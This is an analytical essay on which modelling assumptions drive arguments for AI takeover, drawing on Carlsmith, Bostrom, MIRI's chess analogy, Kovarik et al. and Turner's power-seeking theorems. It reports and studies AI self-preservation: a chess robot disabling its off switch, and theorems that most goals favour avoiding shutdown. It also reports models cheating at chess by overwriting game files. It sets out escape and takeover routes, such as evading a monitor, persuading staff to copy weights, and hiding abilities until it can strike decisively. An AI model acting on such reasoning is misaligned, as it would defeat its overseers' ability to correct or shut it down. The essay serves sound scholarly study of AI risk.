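# Which modelling assumptions make AI takeover look likely

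## What an AI takeover model is, and the three assumptions examined

In an AI takeover, artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, and humans cannot reverse it. Nobody has observed one, so anyone who argues that takeover is likely or unlikely has to reason from a model, such as a set of equations, a list of premises, an analogy with chess or a story about a particular laboratory. These models describe the AI, the humans and the world they share quite differently, and the conclusion often depends more on those descriptions than on facts about existing systems.

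People could also lose power in two other ways that are easy to confuse with AI takeover. First, a group of humans might use AI to seize power over everyone else. The philosopher Adam Bales sets this case aside in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, because in a takeover the AI systems themselves seize power. Second, humans might lose influence gradually, without any seizure. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states serve people partly because they need people's work. Labour has received around 60% of US national income for over a century. If firms replace workers because their competitors do, workers lose that income, and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little reason to heed its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could be permanent. No AI system has to aim for it, so an objection that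 defeats a takeover model may not apply to their scenario.

Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power to make people do things. Incapacitation means that people can no longer secure food, shelter and a decent life. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Takeover, as defined above, is irreversible disenfranchisement, which could happen while people still have plenty to eat. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting such AI is speculative.

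### Models and driving assumptions

A model is a deliberately simplified world in which we can work out what a set of assumptions implies. The risk is that a simplification may produce the conclusion on its own. A Cato Institute review of the economist Dani Rodrik's book *Economics Rules* discusses an everyday example, the minimum wage. Raising it reduces employment if employers can't influence the going wage, but can increase employment if one employer is big enough to set wages.

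Suppose a town's only factory employs ten people at $10 an hour. An eleventh would come only for $11, and the factory would then have to pay everyone $11. Hiring that person would raise the hourly wage bill by $21, from $100 to $121, so the factory doesn't hire if the extra worker would bring in only $15. If a law sets the minimum wage at $11, the first ten already cost $110 and the eleventh adds only $11, so the factory hires. In a town with many competing factories, the same law leads each of them to let go anyone who brings in less than $11. The predicted effect of the law therefore depends on whether the model assumes that employers compete for workers.

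In *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), Robert Solow turned this kind of observation into a method. In the growth model he was attacking, if the savings rate slips slightly, unemployment grows or inflation persists. Solow kept all of that model's assumptions except one, that production combines labour and capital in fixed proportions. Once firms could substitute one for the other, the economy in the standard case settled into steady growth from almost any starting point. Rodrik calls this sort of assumption "critical". Grüne-Yanoff and Marchionni explain in *Modeling model selection in model pluralism* (2018) that many unrealistic assumptions are not critical. For example, a tax on cigarettes raises their price more or less regardless of how many tobacco firms the model contains.

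An assumption is a driving assumption if removing it, while keeping everything else the same, makes the conclusion fail or become much less probable. This test can show that an assumption matters, but not that it is false, which is a separate and mostly empirical question. If two assumptions would each produce the conclusion alone, removing either one changes nothing, so the test misses both.

### Carlsmith's six premises

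*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, states the takeover argument explicitly enough to test this way. The argument has six premises, each conditional on the ones before it, with 2070 as the deadline. The labels below follow *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026).

1. **Possibility.** It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which bring real power (research, military strategy, hacking, persuasion), that make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and that understand what gaining power over people would do for those plans.
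2. **Incentives.** People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. **Alignment difficulty.** It is much harder to build such systems so that they would never seek power in unintended ways, whatever inputs they meet in use, than to build ones that would but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. **Power-seeking.** Some deployed systems meet inputs on which, because of problems with their objectives, they do seek power in unintended and high-impact ways. Carlsmith suggests more than $1 trillion of damage in total as a yardstick.
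5. **Disempowerment.** Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
6. **Catastrophe.** That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

The fifth premise describes takeover. The sixth is a value judgement, which a reader can reject while accepting the first five. "Power" here means roughly whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives, such as money. A system is misaligned if its goals differ from what its designers or users intended, but Carlsmith is concerned with misalignment only where it leads to power-seeking. A faulty system that doesn't seek power can do a lot of harm, but it won't try to keep its power when people try to stop it.

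The argument assumes less than people often think. It does not require a sudden leap in capabilities, a single AI that dominates the rest, or an AI that maximises a mathematical function. Because it assumes so little, people also build more specific models. A theorem about what most goals favour is meant to support premise 4, and a game between humanity and an AI is mainly about premise 5. These models add assumptions beyond the six premises.

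### Closed world, fixed rules, motivated agent

Under the closed-world assumption, the model lists in advance every state, actor and action that matters, and nothing outside the list can happen. Similarly, a navigation app with last year's map finds the fastest route using only the roads on that map. Its estimate of the journey time can be too short if a bridge has since closed, or too long if a new ferry has started running.

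Critics of takeover arguments tend to question the step from skill in a narrow domain to power in the wider world. Mind Matters' *Why AI Chess Champs Are Not Taking Over the World* (2021), for instance, objects that an AI's mastery of closed-world games is no sign that it can run everything else. The objection is fair but incomplete, because it doesn't address other ways an AI could get from narrow skill to wider power.

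In a toy model, an AI has one way out of a data centre, past a monitoring program, and succeeds half the time. If the model omitted an obstacle, such as a technician who independently catches half of the attempts that get past the program, the chance of escape falls to 1/4. If it instead omitted a route, such as persuading an employee to carry a copy out of the building, which independently works half the time, the chance rises to 3/4. With both additions, the chance is 3/8 if the technician guards both exits and 5/8 if the technician guards only the first. The complaint that a model is too closed is therefore no reason to raise or lower the estimate until somebody says what is missing.

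Under the rule-bound assumption, the players, their moves, the payoffs and the limits on each player are fixed, and nobody in the model can change or break them. In the textbook sealed-bid auction, each bidder writes down a number and the highest one wins. The auctioneer is in the model, but no bidder can bribe the auctioneer. One could also call the bribe a move missing from the list, so this assumption overlaps with the closed-world one, but the worry here is that the players might rewrite the list. Fixed rules can favour humans, for example if they can always press the off switch, or the AI, for example if humans can never pass a new law or build a second safeguard.

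The motivated-agent assumption is that the AI pursues stable goals consistently and broadly enough to have a reason to compete with humans for control or resources. Having a goal isn't enough. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, makes plans to win, and Carlsmith counts it as a planning agent. But its model of the world covers only the board and doesn't include people or the electricity supply, so it has no reason to compete for control of either.

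Takeover arguments need a stronger assumption, usually that future AI systems will be optimising agents. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) reconstructs the usual argument as saying that such systems will have an incentive to hide their true objective until humans can no longer interfere, which puts humans in an adversarial relationship with them. Nearly all of this follows from assuming that the systems optimise. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that the underlying assumption that AI systems will have goals at all may deserve more scrutiny. Carlsmith defends it by arguing that goal-directed systems are useful, so developers will build them on purpose or training will produce them without their intending it. The researcher Eric Drexler replies that people can and should build advanced AI without goals in the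 relevant sense. If Drexler is right, premise 4 loses its main support, but gradual disempowerment remains just as worrying.

### Goals, expected utility and discounting

The formal models share a small vocabulary. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is a means to it. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an action a is then the average over its possible outcomes o, weighted by their probabilities:

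EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

An expected-utility maximiser picks the action with the highest total.

The standard illustration is a robot that plays chess. In the talk *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that even this robot would resist being turned off unless its designers took great care. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reasoned that a robot that is off plays no chess, so a robot whose goal is good chess should try to stay on. In an invented example, the robot's utility is the number of good games it plays. If it leaves its off switch alone, there is a 30% chance that the owner turns it off before it plays any, and otherwise it plays 100, so its expected utility is 70. If disabling the switch takes the time of ten games, the expected utility of disabling it is 90, so the robot disables it. The calculation includes no fear of death.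 The robot would leave the switch alone if disabling it took the time of forty games, or if the utility function subtracted 50 for defying the owner.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the general idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain means because these raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. These means include surviving and keeping one's present goals from being altered, since an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if it continues to hold it. Omohundro had called such tendencies "drives", which will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests a psychological urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other aims, not because they have a drive to file them. Bostrom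 also adds qualifications that later retellings often drop. The argument that agents will seek survival assumes a goal that extends some way into the future, and a software agent that can copy itself may place little value on preserving any particular copy.

Thorstad argues that even if power would help with many goals, as Bostrom says, it doesn't follow that many agents will pursue it, because agents usually have several goals at once. Thorstad has many uses for money but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. The takeover argument also needs a third, much stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Whether the AI in the chess example would do so depends on what else is in its utility function.

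Expected utility covers a single choice. For choices that follow one another, theorists mostly use a Markov decision process. It consists of a list of states, a list of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The value of a policy is the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

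V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

If outcomes depend on chance, V is the expected value of this sum. The optimal policy is the one with the highest value. Suppose a robot can earn 1 in every period for as long as it stays on, or collect 5 at once and shut down permanently. Staying on is worth 1/(1 − γ), so the robot stays on if γ is above 0.8 and shuts down if γ is below 0.8. For example, staying on is worth 10 when γ is 0.9, but only 2 when γ is 0.5. The choice changes even though the world and the rewards stay the same, so the discount factor is a driving assumption in this small model.

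Predicting an AI's behaviour from the optimal policy of such a process means making all three of the larger assumptions. The world is closed, because the list of states is complete. The rules are fixed, because the probabilities and rewards do not change. And the agent always pursues a single reward function, because it follows the optimal policy. Theorems on power-seeking start from these assumptions.

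### Likely, or only possible

How much losing an assumption weakens an argument depends on how strong the conclusion is. One coherent path to takeover is enough to show that takeover is possible, but showing that it is likely means showing that most of the probability lies on such paths, which requires evidence for every driving assumption.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the companion to instrumental convergence, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom presents this as a claim about what is possible, and it doesn't include an estimate of how often developers will end up with a dangerous combination. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, whose objection Bales and colleagues discuss, points out that the goals future systems actually get are what matter, and that human intentions and training will constrain those goals.

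Some people make the strong claim. Leonard Dung's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* argues that misaligned AI will disempower humanity by 2100. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), as quoted by J. Dmitri Gallow, treats existential catastrophe as the "default outcome" of building machine superintelligence, and Eliezer Yudkowsky takes a similar view of extinction. In early 2024, Bales and colleagues described those who expect extinction by default as a small but vocal group. Carlsmith argues only for a "disturbingly substantive chance". Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably but still thinks the possibility deserves study. Thorstad doubts that the leading arguments establish even the kind of power-seeking they rely on.

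Reviewers of this literature have mostly been skeptical of confident claims. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023), Rose Hadshar concluded that it is hard to be extremely confident either that the risk is large or that there is none. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes this conclusion.

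## The argument from chess, and what a closed board leaves out

The simplest model of an AI takeover is a game of chess against a much stronger player. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, set out the reasoning behind it in the essay *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). Yudkowsky can't guess what Garry Kasparov will play next, and would make the same guesses if an ordinary grandmaster were playing instead. Believing that Kasparov is the stronger of the two means expecting Kasparov to win, and that prediction can be reliable even if Yudkowsky can't predict any of the moves.

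Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, applied this to a war between humanity and an AI. As the blogger titotal reports in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, Miles thinks it pointless to go through the details of such a war, because an amateur can't expect to beat a grandmaster either. At its strongest, the argument has three steps:

1. If your opponent is far better than you, your failure to see how you will lose is no evidence that you won't.
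2. AI systems could surpass humans at science, strategy and persuasion by at least as much as chess programs surpass them at chess.
3. In a struggle between humans and AI over the future, skill of this kind would decide the outcome.

Humans should therefore expect to lose such a struggle, and it is a mistake to ask exactly how the AI would win. The gap in chess is large. The chess program Stockfish is rated about 3653, according to the technology site TechSpot, nearly 800 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated d points below an opponent can expect to score a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) of the points, with a draw counting as half a point. For a gap of 800, that is about one point in a hundred games.

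MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), a long statement of the institute's position, uses board games to argue that AI won't stop at the human level. Within a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best, and AlphaGo Zero took three days to go from knowing nothing about Go to playing better than any human. *The Problem* also uses board games to describe a conflict between AI and people. The chess program Stockfish takes pieces and restricts its opponent's options because this helps it win, not out of hatred. MIRI expects a misaligned superintelligence (an AI that substantially surpasses humans at everything, including science and war) to treat people in the same way, with the physical universe as the board. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively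 and soon.

Go is a favourable example, though, because progress in chess was slower. Chess programs were playing in human tournaments by 1967, but none beat a reigning world champion in a match until 1997. Progress that slow would give people years with AI systems of roughly human ability, which could help them study, guard against or fight a stronger one. So Go is good evidence that AI progress need not stop at human level, but weak evidence that AI will pass that level before anyone can react.

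### What makes the forecast safe in chess

A reader commenting on a repost of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that coins have the same property as Kasparov. Nobody can predict a single toss, but anyone can predict that many tosses will come up heads about half the time. Coins aren't intelligent, so that confidence must come from something else, which is the stable pattern over many tosses. Confidence in Kasparov comes from a long record of games under the same rules. Takeovers have no record, so anyone who forecasts one has to argue that a struggle over the future resembles chess in the features that make skill so decisive there. I count six: known rules, equal forces, easy practice, a single winner, no outsiders, and a program built to win.

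Chess players know every rule and see every piece, but people outside chess do not. Someone in the 10th century who was asked to list ways of cooling a room, for instance, would not have thought of air conditioning. Defenders of the analogy expect a superintelligence to surprise us in the same way. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* questions this because people now know the laws of physics fairly well. They can foresee the main steps of a takeover, such as hacking, bribery, impersonation and perhaps building robots, though not the details. The essay makes an exception for software. In 2021, for example, researchers found that the Pegasus spyware could take over a phone by building a small working computer out of the instructions for decoding an old image format. Software is exact and repeatable, like chess, so a clever attacker can search it for surprises in a way that isn't possible with a society.

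A Go program can practise by playing itself millions of times, losing only computing time, but an AI can't rehearse the conquest of a civilisation. MIRI's answer is that a very fast thinker would work like the designers of space probes, who plan carefully and run simulations because real tests are slow and expensive. This helps only as far as the simulations are accurate. Humans have never practised resisting a superintelligence either.

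In chess, whatever one player gains the other loses, but humans and an AI might both do better by trading than by fighting. Economists since David Ricardo have known that even a party who is better at everything can gain from trade. MIRI replies that this argument fails when the stronger party gains more by overpowering the weaker one. People stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars. The reply assumes that AI systems could replace human labour completely and could overpower humans with little loss to themselves, but the chess argument was supposed to help establish that second assumption.

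Finally, chess players aren't allowed outside help during a game. A real conflict would involve governments, companies and other AI systems. titotal suggests that a less intelligent AI working with humans might beat a more intelligent rogue one, though outsiders could also side with the rogue AI.

### How many pieces is skill worth?

At the start of a conflict with AI, humans would control nearly all the world's factories, weapons and power stations. Chess can be used to measure how far such a lead makes up for a lack of skill, because strong players have long given weaker opponents "odds" by starting without one or more of their own pieces.

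titotal, whose rating is about 1100, tried this against Stockfish 14. On equal terms the Elo formula gives titotal one win in 1.3 million games. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal lost only one game in ten. The method was to avoid obvious blunders and exchange pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count (queen 9, rook 5, bishop and knight 3 each, pawn 1), titotal began with 39 points of material against 30, a lead of 30%. Once both sides have exchanged all their bishops and knights, the count is 27 against 18, a lead of 50%, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left with which to set traps. With two bishops missing, titotal won about half the games. With only a rook missing, the first win took around fifty attempts. titotal concludes that at some level of disadvantage no amount of intelligence is enough.

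The choice of opponent matters a great deal. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of titotal's post objected that programs such as Stockfish choose moves as if their opponent will reply perfectly, so in a lost position they miss most of their chances to draw a human into a mistake. Developers have since built versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, for playing at odds. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who helps to run them, described Hikaru Nakamura's matches against them in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025). Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) cover longer series of games.

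| Human side | What Leela gave up | Time per player | Result for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura | Knight | Blitz (a few minutes) | Won 14–2 |
| Nakamura | Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
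| Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | Queen, in return for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Lost 14–20 |

Several grandmasters tried the queen-for-knight challenge, but Xiong was the only player to beat the program overall. titotal had found a grandmaster who scored 80% at knight odds against an older program, Komodo. The conditions may have differed, but anyone who had used that score to estimate how much extra material humans need would have greatly overestimated how well Nakamura would do. The program had become better at exploiting human mistakes, though a knight was worth as much as before.

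Thinking time also affects how much material skill can make up for. At rook odds, Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in blitz but only 2321 in slow games, where it still moved at blitz speed. Even so, every human who won a slow game at rook odds had an accuracy score of at least 97%. If these results carry over at all, humans would do much better in a conflict lasting years than in one lasting hours.

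The value of extra material also depends on the player's skill. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimates that an extra knight is worth around 1,000 rating points to an international master (the rank below grandmaster) but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon blunder it away. Similarly, the value of humanity's resources against an AI would depend on how well governments and companies could coordinate in using them, and we have no equivalent of a chess rating to measure this.

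Equal forces are thus a driving assumption of the chess argument. If the stronger player gives up enough pieces, they lose despite the same gap in skill. It's hard to say how large the handicap would be in a real conflict. An AI that humans caught early might depend on them for electricity and hardware, which is a far worse position than lacking a queen, and titotal remarks that it's hard to outthink a missile heading for your servers. MIRI expects a superintelligence to hide its abilities and intentions until it can strike decisively. The chess argument leaves out this option of waiting, because chess players agree on the handicap before the first move. Including it raises the estimated risk, since an AI that chose its own moment could wait until companies had given it money, machines and authority.

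### Forecasts that fail after ten days

A better chess player can see further ahead by calculating more, because both players know exactly where every piece stands. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that intelligence doesn't give this advantage in much of the physical world. Their argument concerns chaotic systems, such as the weather, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Large simulations predict the weather fairly well for a few days, but after about 10 days they do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate.

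Suppose an initial error ε grows to ε × e^(λt) after time t, where λ is the rate of growth, and a forecast becomes useless when the error reaches Δ. The forecast then lasts for

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/ε)

Because of the logarithm, even enormous improvements in measurement extend the forecast only slightly. In a hypothetical system where errors double every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by about ten days, and a million times more precise by about twenty. Quantum uncertainty also sets a minimum for ε that no intelligence can reduce. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably also makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate, but they treat the extent of chaos in the brain as an open question.

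This rules out some takeover stories. Nintil discusses one in which an AI throws cupcakes at a puppy in a temperature-controlled room, which sets off a chain of accidents that starts a civil war in Brazil a few days later. No plausible model of the world is accurate enough for a plan like that. Persuasion has limits too. Nintil argues that Hitler's oratory worked because many Germans already felt humiliated after the First World War, and that no speaker could have convinced them that paperclips mattered more than anything else.

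But an agent doesn't need to predict everything to get its way. Readers of Heninger and Johnson's post replied that people cope with unpredictable weather by preparing for whatever comes, and that an expert pinball player keeps the ball in the parts of the table where the player can control it. Short forecasts are enough for someone who keeps watching and correcting. Another reader added that an agent who loses contact with a chaotic system also loses control of it. The plans that remain workable are therefore those that succeed under many circumstances, such as gathering money, computers and allies. These plans need repeated intervention, so humans would probably have more chances to notice them than to notice one perfectly aimed nudge.

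Nintil doesn't think any of this makes humans safe. The essay imagines a company like Google whose employees communicate by telepathy, forget nothing and think 100 times faster than ordinary people. Nintil argues that, given enough time, such a company could threaten humanity's existence without any new physics or superhuman persuasion. Chaos undermines the picture of an unbeatable opponent who foresees every reply, but a much less capable opponent might still pose that threat.

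### Trying to win, on and off the board

The online essay *Chess bots do not have goals* makes a different objection to the analogy. A chess program chooses moves that win, but it doesn't object when its opponent makes an illegal move, make illegal moves of its own, or look for more games to win. All of these would make sense if it were trying to win in the sense that a person is. The essay attributes their absence to training, which only ever rewarded choosing legal moves.

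Suppose one utility function assigns value to winning at chess by any means, and another assigns value only to winning by legal moves. Both rank moves on the board identically, so even a million games couldn't distinguish them. They differ on actions off the board, such as threatening the opponent or seizing the building's power supply. Training on chess positions doesn't test those actions, so skill at chess is no evidence that a system has the first, more dangerous function.

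The essay claims that chess programs don't bait weaker opponents into mistakes, but Leela's odds versions avoid exchanges and steer towards complicated positions where humans go wrong. They still use only legal moves, so the essay's main point stands.

A member of MIRI's staff replied that chess programs are safe because they are narrow, not because they lack goals. A program that can only name a piece and a square can't hurt anyone, whatever it is trying to do, and engineers could check all of its possible outputs in advance. On this account, *The Problem* uses chess only to answer people who say that AI will never beat humans at a cognitive task, or never pursue an objective over many steps. That is a reasonable use of the example, but it means chess shows only that a machine can combine great skill with persistence, and leaves open whether a more general system would use them against people.

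General-purpose models do sometimes break the rules of the game. Fortune (2025) reported that when Palisade Research told several of them to beat the chess engine Stockfish, many cheated, for instance by overwriting the game's files. Whether that reflects a lasting goal depends on how developers train such models, and evidence from chess programs can't settle it. If an AI has no reason to compete with humans, there is no contest for them to lose, however large the gap in skill.

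### Who gains from an open world?

MIRI answers the objection that the world is not a chessboard by arguing that a much smarter adversary is harder to outmanoeuvre in real life than in chess, because real life offers many more options. In its view, humans could anticipate a hundred lines of attack and still miss most of the possible ones. titotal, who rejects the chess argument, agrees that secret information, new technology, betrayal and a wider range of strategies favour the more intelligent side.

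This argument has some merit. Someone who is better at searching for moves gains more from having more moves to search. MIRI adds that an AI could try many approaches at once and would need only one to succeed. If it tried 100 approaches, each with an independent 1% chance of working, the probability that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

With the same numbers, the probability of success is much lower if the approaches share a weakness. If all 100 depend on the same data centre, and humans have an 80% chance of shutting it down in time, the probability falls to about 13%. If the AI has to try them one after another, and the first failure leads humans to shut it down for good, the probability is 1%. More options help the AI most when they fail independently and failures carry no penalty. So the reply works against people who find the world's complexity reassuring in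 itself, but it doesn't establish that complexity favours the AI.

Stockfish's rating doesn't matter if its human opponent is allowed to unplug the computer, unless the computer is allowed to persuade a caretaker to lock the room first. That would take skill at something other than chess. But an AI doesn't have to be better than humans at everything. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* points out that Stockfish misjudges some positions that a beginner can understand and still beats every human, so finding silly weaknesses in an AI is little reassurance.

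Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, defend the pessimistic conclusion at length in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Lawfare's reviewer lists three questions that the book leaves unsettled, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. That seems right if we consider only the chess argument, which shows that it would be foolish to count on winning but not that humans would almost certainly lose.

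### What a model would need in order to test the argument

If chess is the wrong model, *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) can help us work out what a better one would look like. It starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It then considers an extreme version, on which an AI that pursued almost any goal people could specify to the limit would cause human extinction. The paper doesn't take a side on whether this is true, but examines what a model would have to contain before we could learn anything from it about the argument for this claim.

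They illustrate their method with an example in which Alice plans to fly a rocket to the Moon by pointing it straight at the Moon. Bob says it will miss, because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. Even a very crude model might test Bob's argument if it includes the Moon's motion, but a model in which the Moon stands still can't, however accurate it is about fuel and air resistance.

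The argument for extinction goes as follows. People can't specify exactly what they care about, since concepts such as "happiness" or "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics. An AI with a slightly wrong goal has reason to take its surroundings apart for resources. Humans need those surroundings to live, and might also get in the AI's way. Restrictions on the AI won't save humans, because a sufficiently powerful agent will find a way around them.

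Kovarik and colleagues illustrate this last step with a robot told to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could promise someone a reward for carrying out its instructions, build a helper from its own parts, rub out the chalk, or find a way to influence people that its designers hadn't thought of. Each step of the argument and each of the robot's four escapes gives a condition on the model. Another condition is that the model's builder was at least trying to represent the thing in question. The table applies these conditions to chess. A model has to meet the first four and at least one of the last four.

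| Condition on the model | Does chess meet it? |
|---|---|
| Its makers were trying to describe the real phenomenon | No. Chess is an accurate model of chess, but only a metaphor for a war |
| Human concerns are not built in as labels, such as a button marked "harm" | No. The rules define winning and losing outright, and nothing on the board stands for human welfare |
| The agent can modify or dismantle almost anything | No. It can capture pieces, but not the board, the clock or the opponent's chair |
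| Some outcomes represent human extinction | No. Calling checkmate "extinction" only changes its name |
| Other agents or powerful processes react flexibly to the agent | Yes, in the form of the opponent, though the program can't recruit the opponent as a helper |
| The agent can copy itself | No. A pawn can become a queen, but the program can't make a second program |
| Limits on the agent lie inside the world, where it could attack them | No. Software outside the game enforces the rules |
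| Things can happen that the designers did not know were possible | No. Strategies can be surprising, but the rules are complete |

Chess meets only one of the conditions, and only in a limited sense. The opponent counts as another agent, but that condition is there because a restricted AI might act through other people, which no chess program can do. These shortcomings count against anyone who treats a chess engine's results as a forecast of how a takeover would go. It would be unfair to hold them against MIRI if, as its staff member explained, chess was only meant to show that machines can be skilful and persistent.

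Kovarik and colleagues would also like a model to be solvable, meaning that an outstanding team of experts could find a near-optimal strategy for each goal of interest and prove that it is near-optimal. Simple Markov decision processes and some kinds of poker are solvable in this sense, but the real world and a perfect simulation of it are not.

Each of the other conditions makes a model harder to solve. If the agent can dismantle anything, the model has to describe what everything is made of. If the limits on the agent lie inside the world, the model has to include the locks, the guards and the computer that the agent runs on. And if the designers don't know everything that can happen, they can hardly prove which strategy is best. Kovarik and colleagues use example environments to show that the conditions are independent of one another, but none of these environments is solvable. Full chess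 is too closed to test the extinction argument, and it is also too large to solve in practice, although computers have worked out perfect play for endgames with up to seven pieces.

An unsolvable model can still be useful for experiments. But the most informative experiments might involve building very powerful AI, which is dangerous if the hypothesis is true. Kovarik and colleagues therefore raise the possibility that current scientific methods cannot show whether AI poses an extinction risk. This is a reason to be less confident in either direction, because a simple model in which humans keep control can fail the same conditions as one in which they lose it.

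Their conclusion is limited because its conditions come from one particular argument, which assumes an AI capable of optimising without bound. A claim about weaker systems might need a less elaborate model. The conditions also don't rule out breaking the problem into parts and studying each in a model simple enough to solve. For example, theorists can use a Markov decision process to prove results about whether most goals give an agent a reason to gain power, though such a model is closed and rule-bound.

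## Theorems that most goals favour seeking power

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis covers a wide range of goals, so analysing a single agent, such as a chess-playing robot, cannot establish it. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) found a way to compare all the goals that an agent might have in a given environment. They show that in many environments, more goals give an agent a reason to stay on than a reason to shut down. This result doesn't depend on human instincts, which is their reply to researchers who had suggested that people expect AI to seek power only because they credit machines with such instincts. The final version of the paper appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, and most later theorems about power-seeking build on it.

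### Counting goals for a robot with an off switch

Turner and colleagues remove the rewards from a Markov decision process, leaving only the states and the moves between them. They then ask which moves would be best under each possible reward function.

Suppose a robot is standing in a doorway. It can switch itself off permanently or walk into a hall. Once in the hall, it can stay there for good or enter one of three rooms, which it can't leave. So the robot can end up in any of five states: off, in the hall, or in one of the three rooms.

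A policy's visit distribution records how often the policy puts the agent in each state, with later visits scaled down by the discount factor γ. If γ is 0.9 and the robot walks through the hall into room A and stays there, the counts are 1 for the doorway, 0.9 for the hall and 8.1 for room A. If it presses the switch instead, the counts are 1 for the doorway and 9 for off. The policy's value is the sum of each count times the reward for that state. The counts don't depend on the rewards, so the set of visit distributions available from a state describes what the agent could do from there, whatever its goal.

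Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by the best value the agent could get from a state, averaged over reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the value of the optimal policy, and E is the average over reward functions R. The formula subtracts the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect, and rescales the result so that it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the highest of n rewards averages n/(n + 1). A robot that is off has only one future, so its power is 1/2. In the hall it can choose among four places to settle, so its power is 4/5. If it then enters a room, its power falls back to 1/2. A robot following the best policy therefore usually gains some power and then gives it up.

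"Most" also has an exact meaning here. Five different rewards, say 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, can be assigned to the five places in 120 ways. A sufficiently patient robot settles at the place with the 5. That place is the off switch in 24 of the arrangements, so the robot shuts down in a fifth of them and walks into the hall in the other four fifths. Turner and colleagues call the full set of arrangements an orbit. A comparison holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, it is true in at least as many arrangements as the opposite comparison.

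The chance that shutdown is best also depends on how much the robot values future rewards, which is set by the discount factor γ. With random rewards between 0 and 1, that chance is 0.5 − 0.3γ. It is 50% for a robot that cares only about the next step (γ = 0), 23% when γ is 0.9, and approaches 20% as γ approaches 1.

Thorstad restates the two main theorems roughly as follows:

1. **More options, more power.** If the futures available from one state include a relabelled copy of the futures available from another, the state with more futures has at least as much power under most reward functions, for any discount factor.
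2. **Keeping options open tends to be optimal.** Suppose two actions lead to separate regions that the agent can't reach in any other way. If the futures in one region include a relabelled copy of the futures in the other, then entering the region with more futures is at least as likely to be optimal under most reward functions.

The proof takes any arrangement of rewards under which pressing the off switch is best, and swaps the rewards for off and the hall. The robot can now collect exactly as much by settling in the hall as it would have collected by shutting down, and shutting down has become worse. Every arrangement that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours the hall, so those that favour shutdown can't be in the majority.

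Another theorem covers agents so patient that they care only about their average reward over unlimited time. Their choices depend only on the states where they could end up, and they tend not to end up in any particular one. They therefore tend to avoid shutdown, which is usually a single state in such models. In Pac-Man, for example, touching a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while surviving lets the player reach thousands of others. Most reward functions favour avoiding the ghost, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's score.

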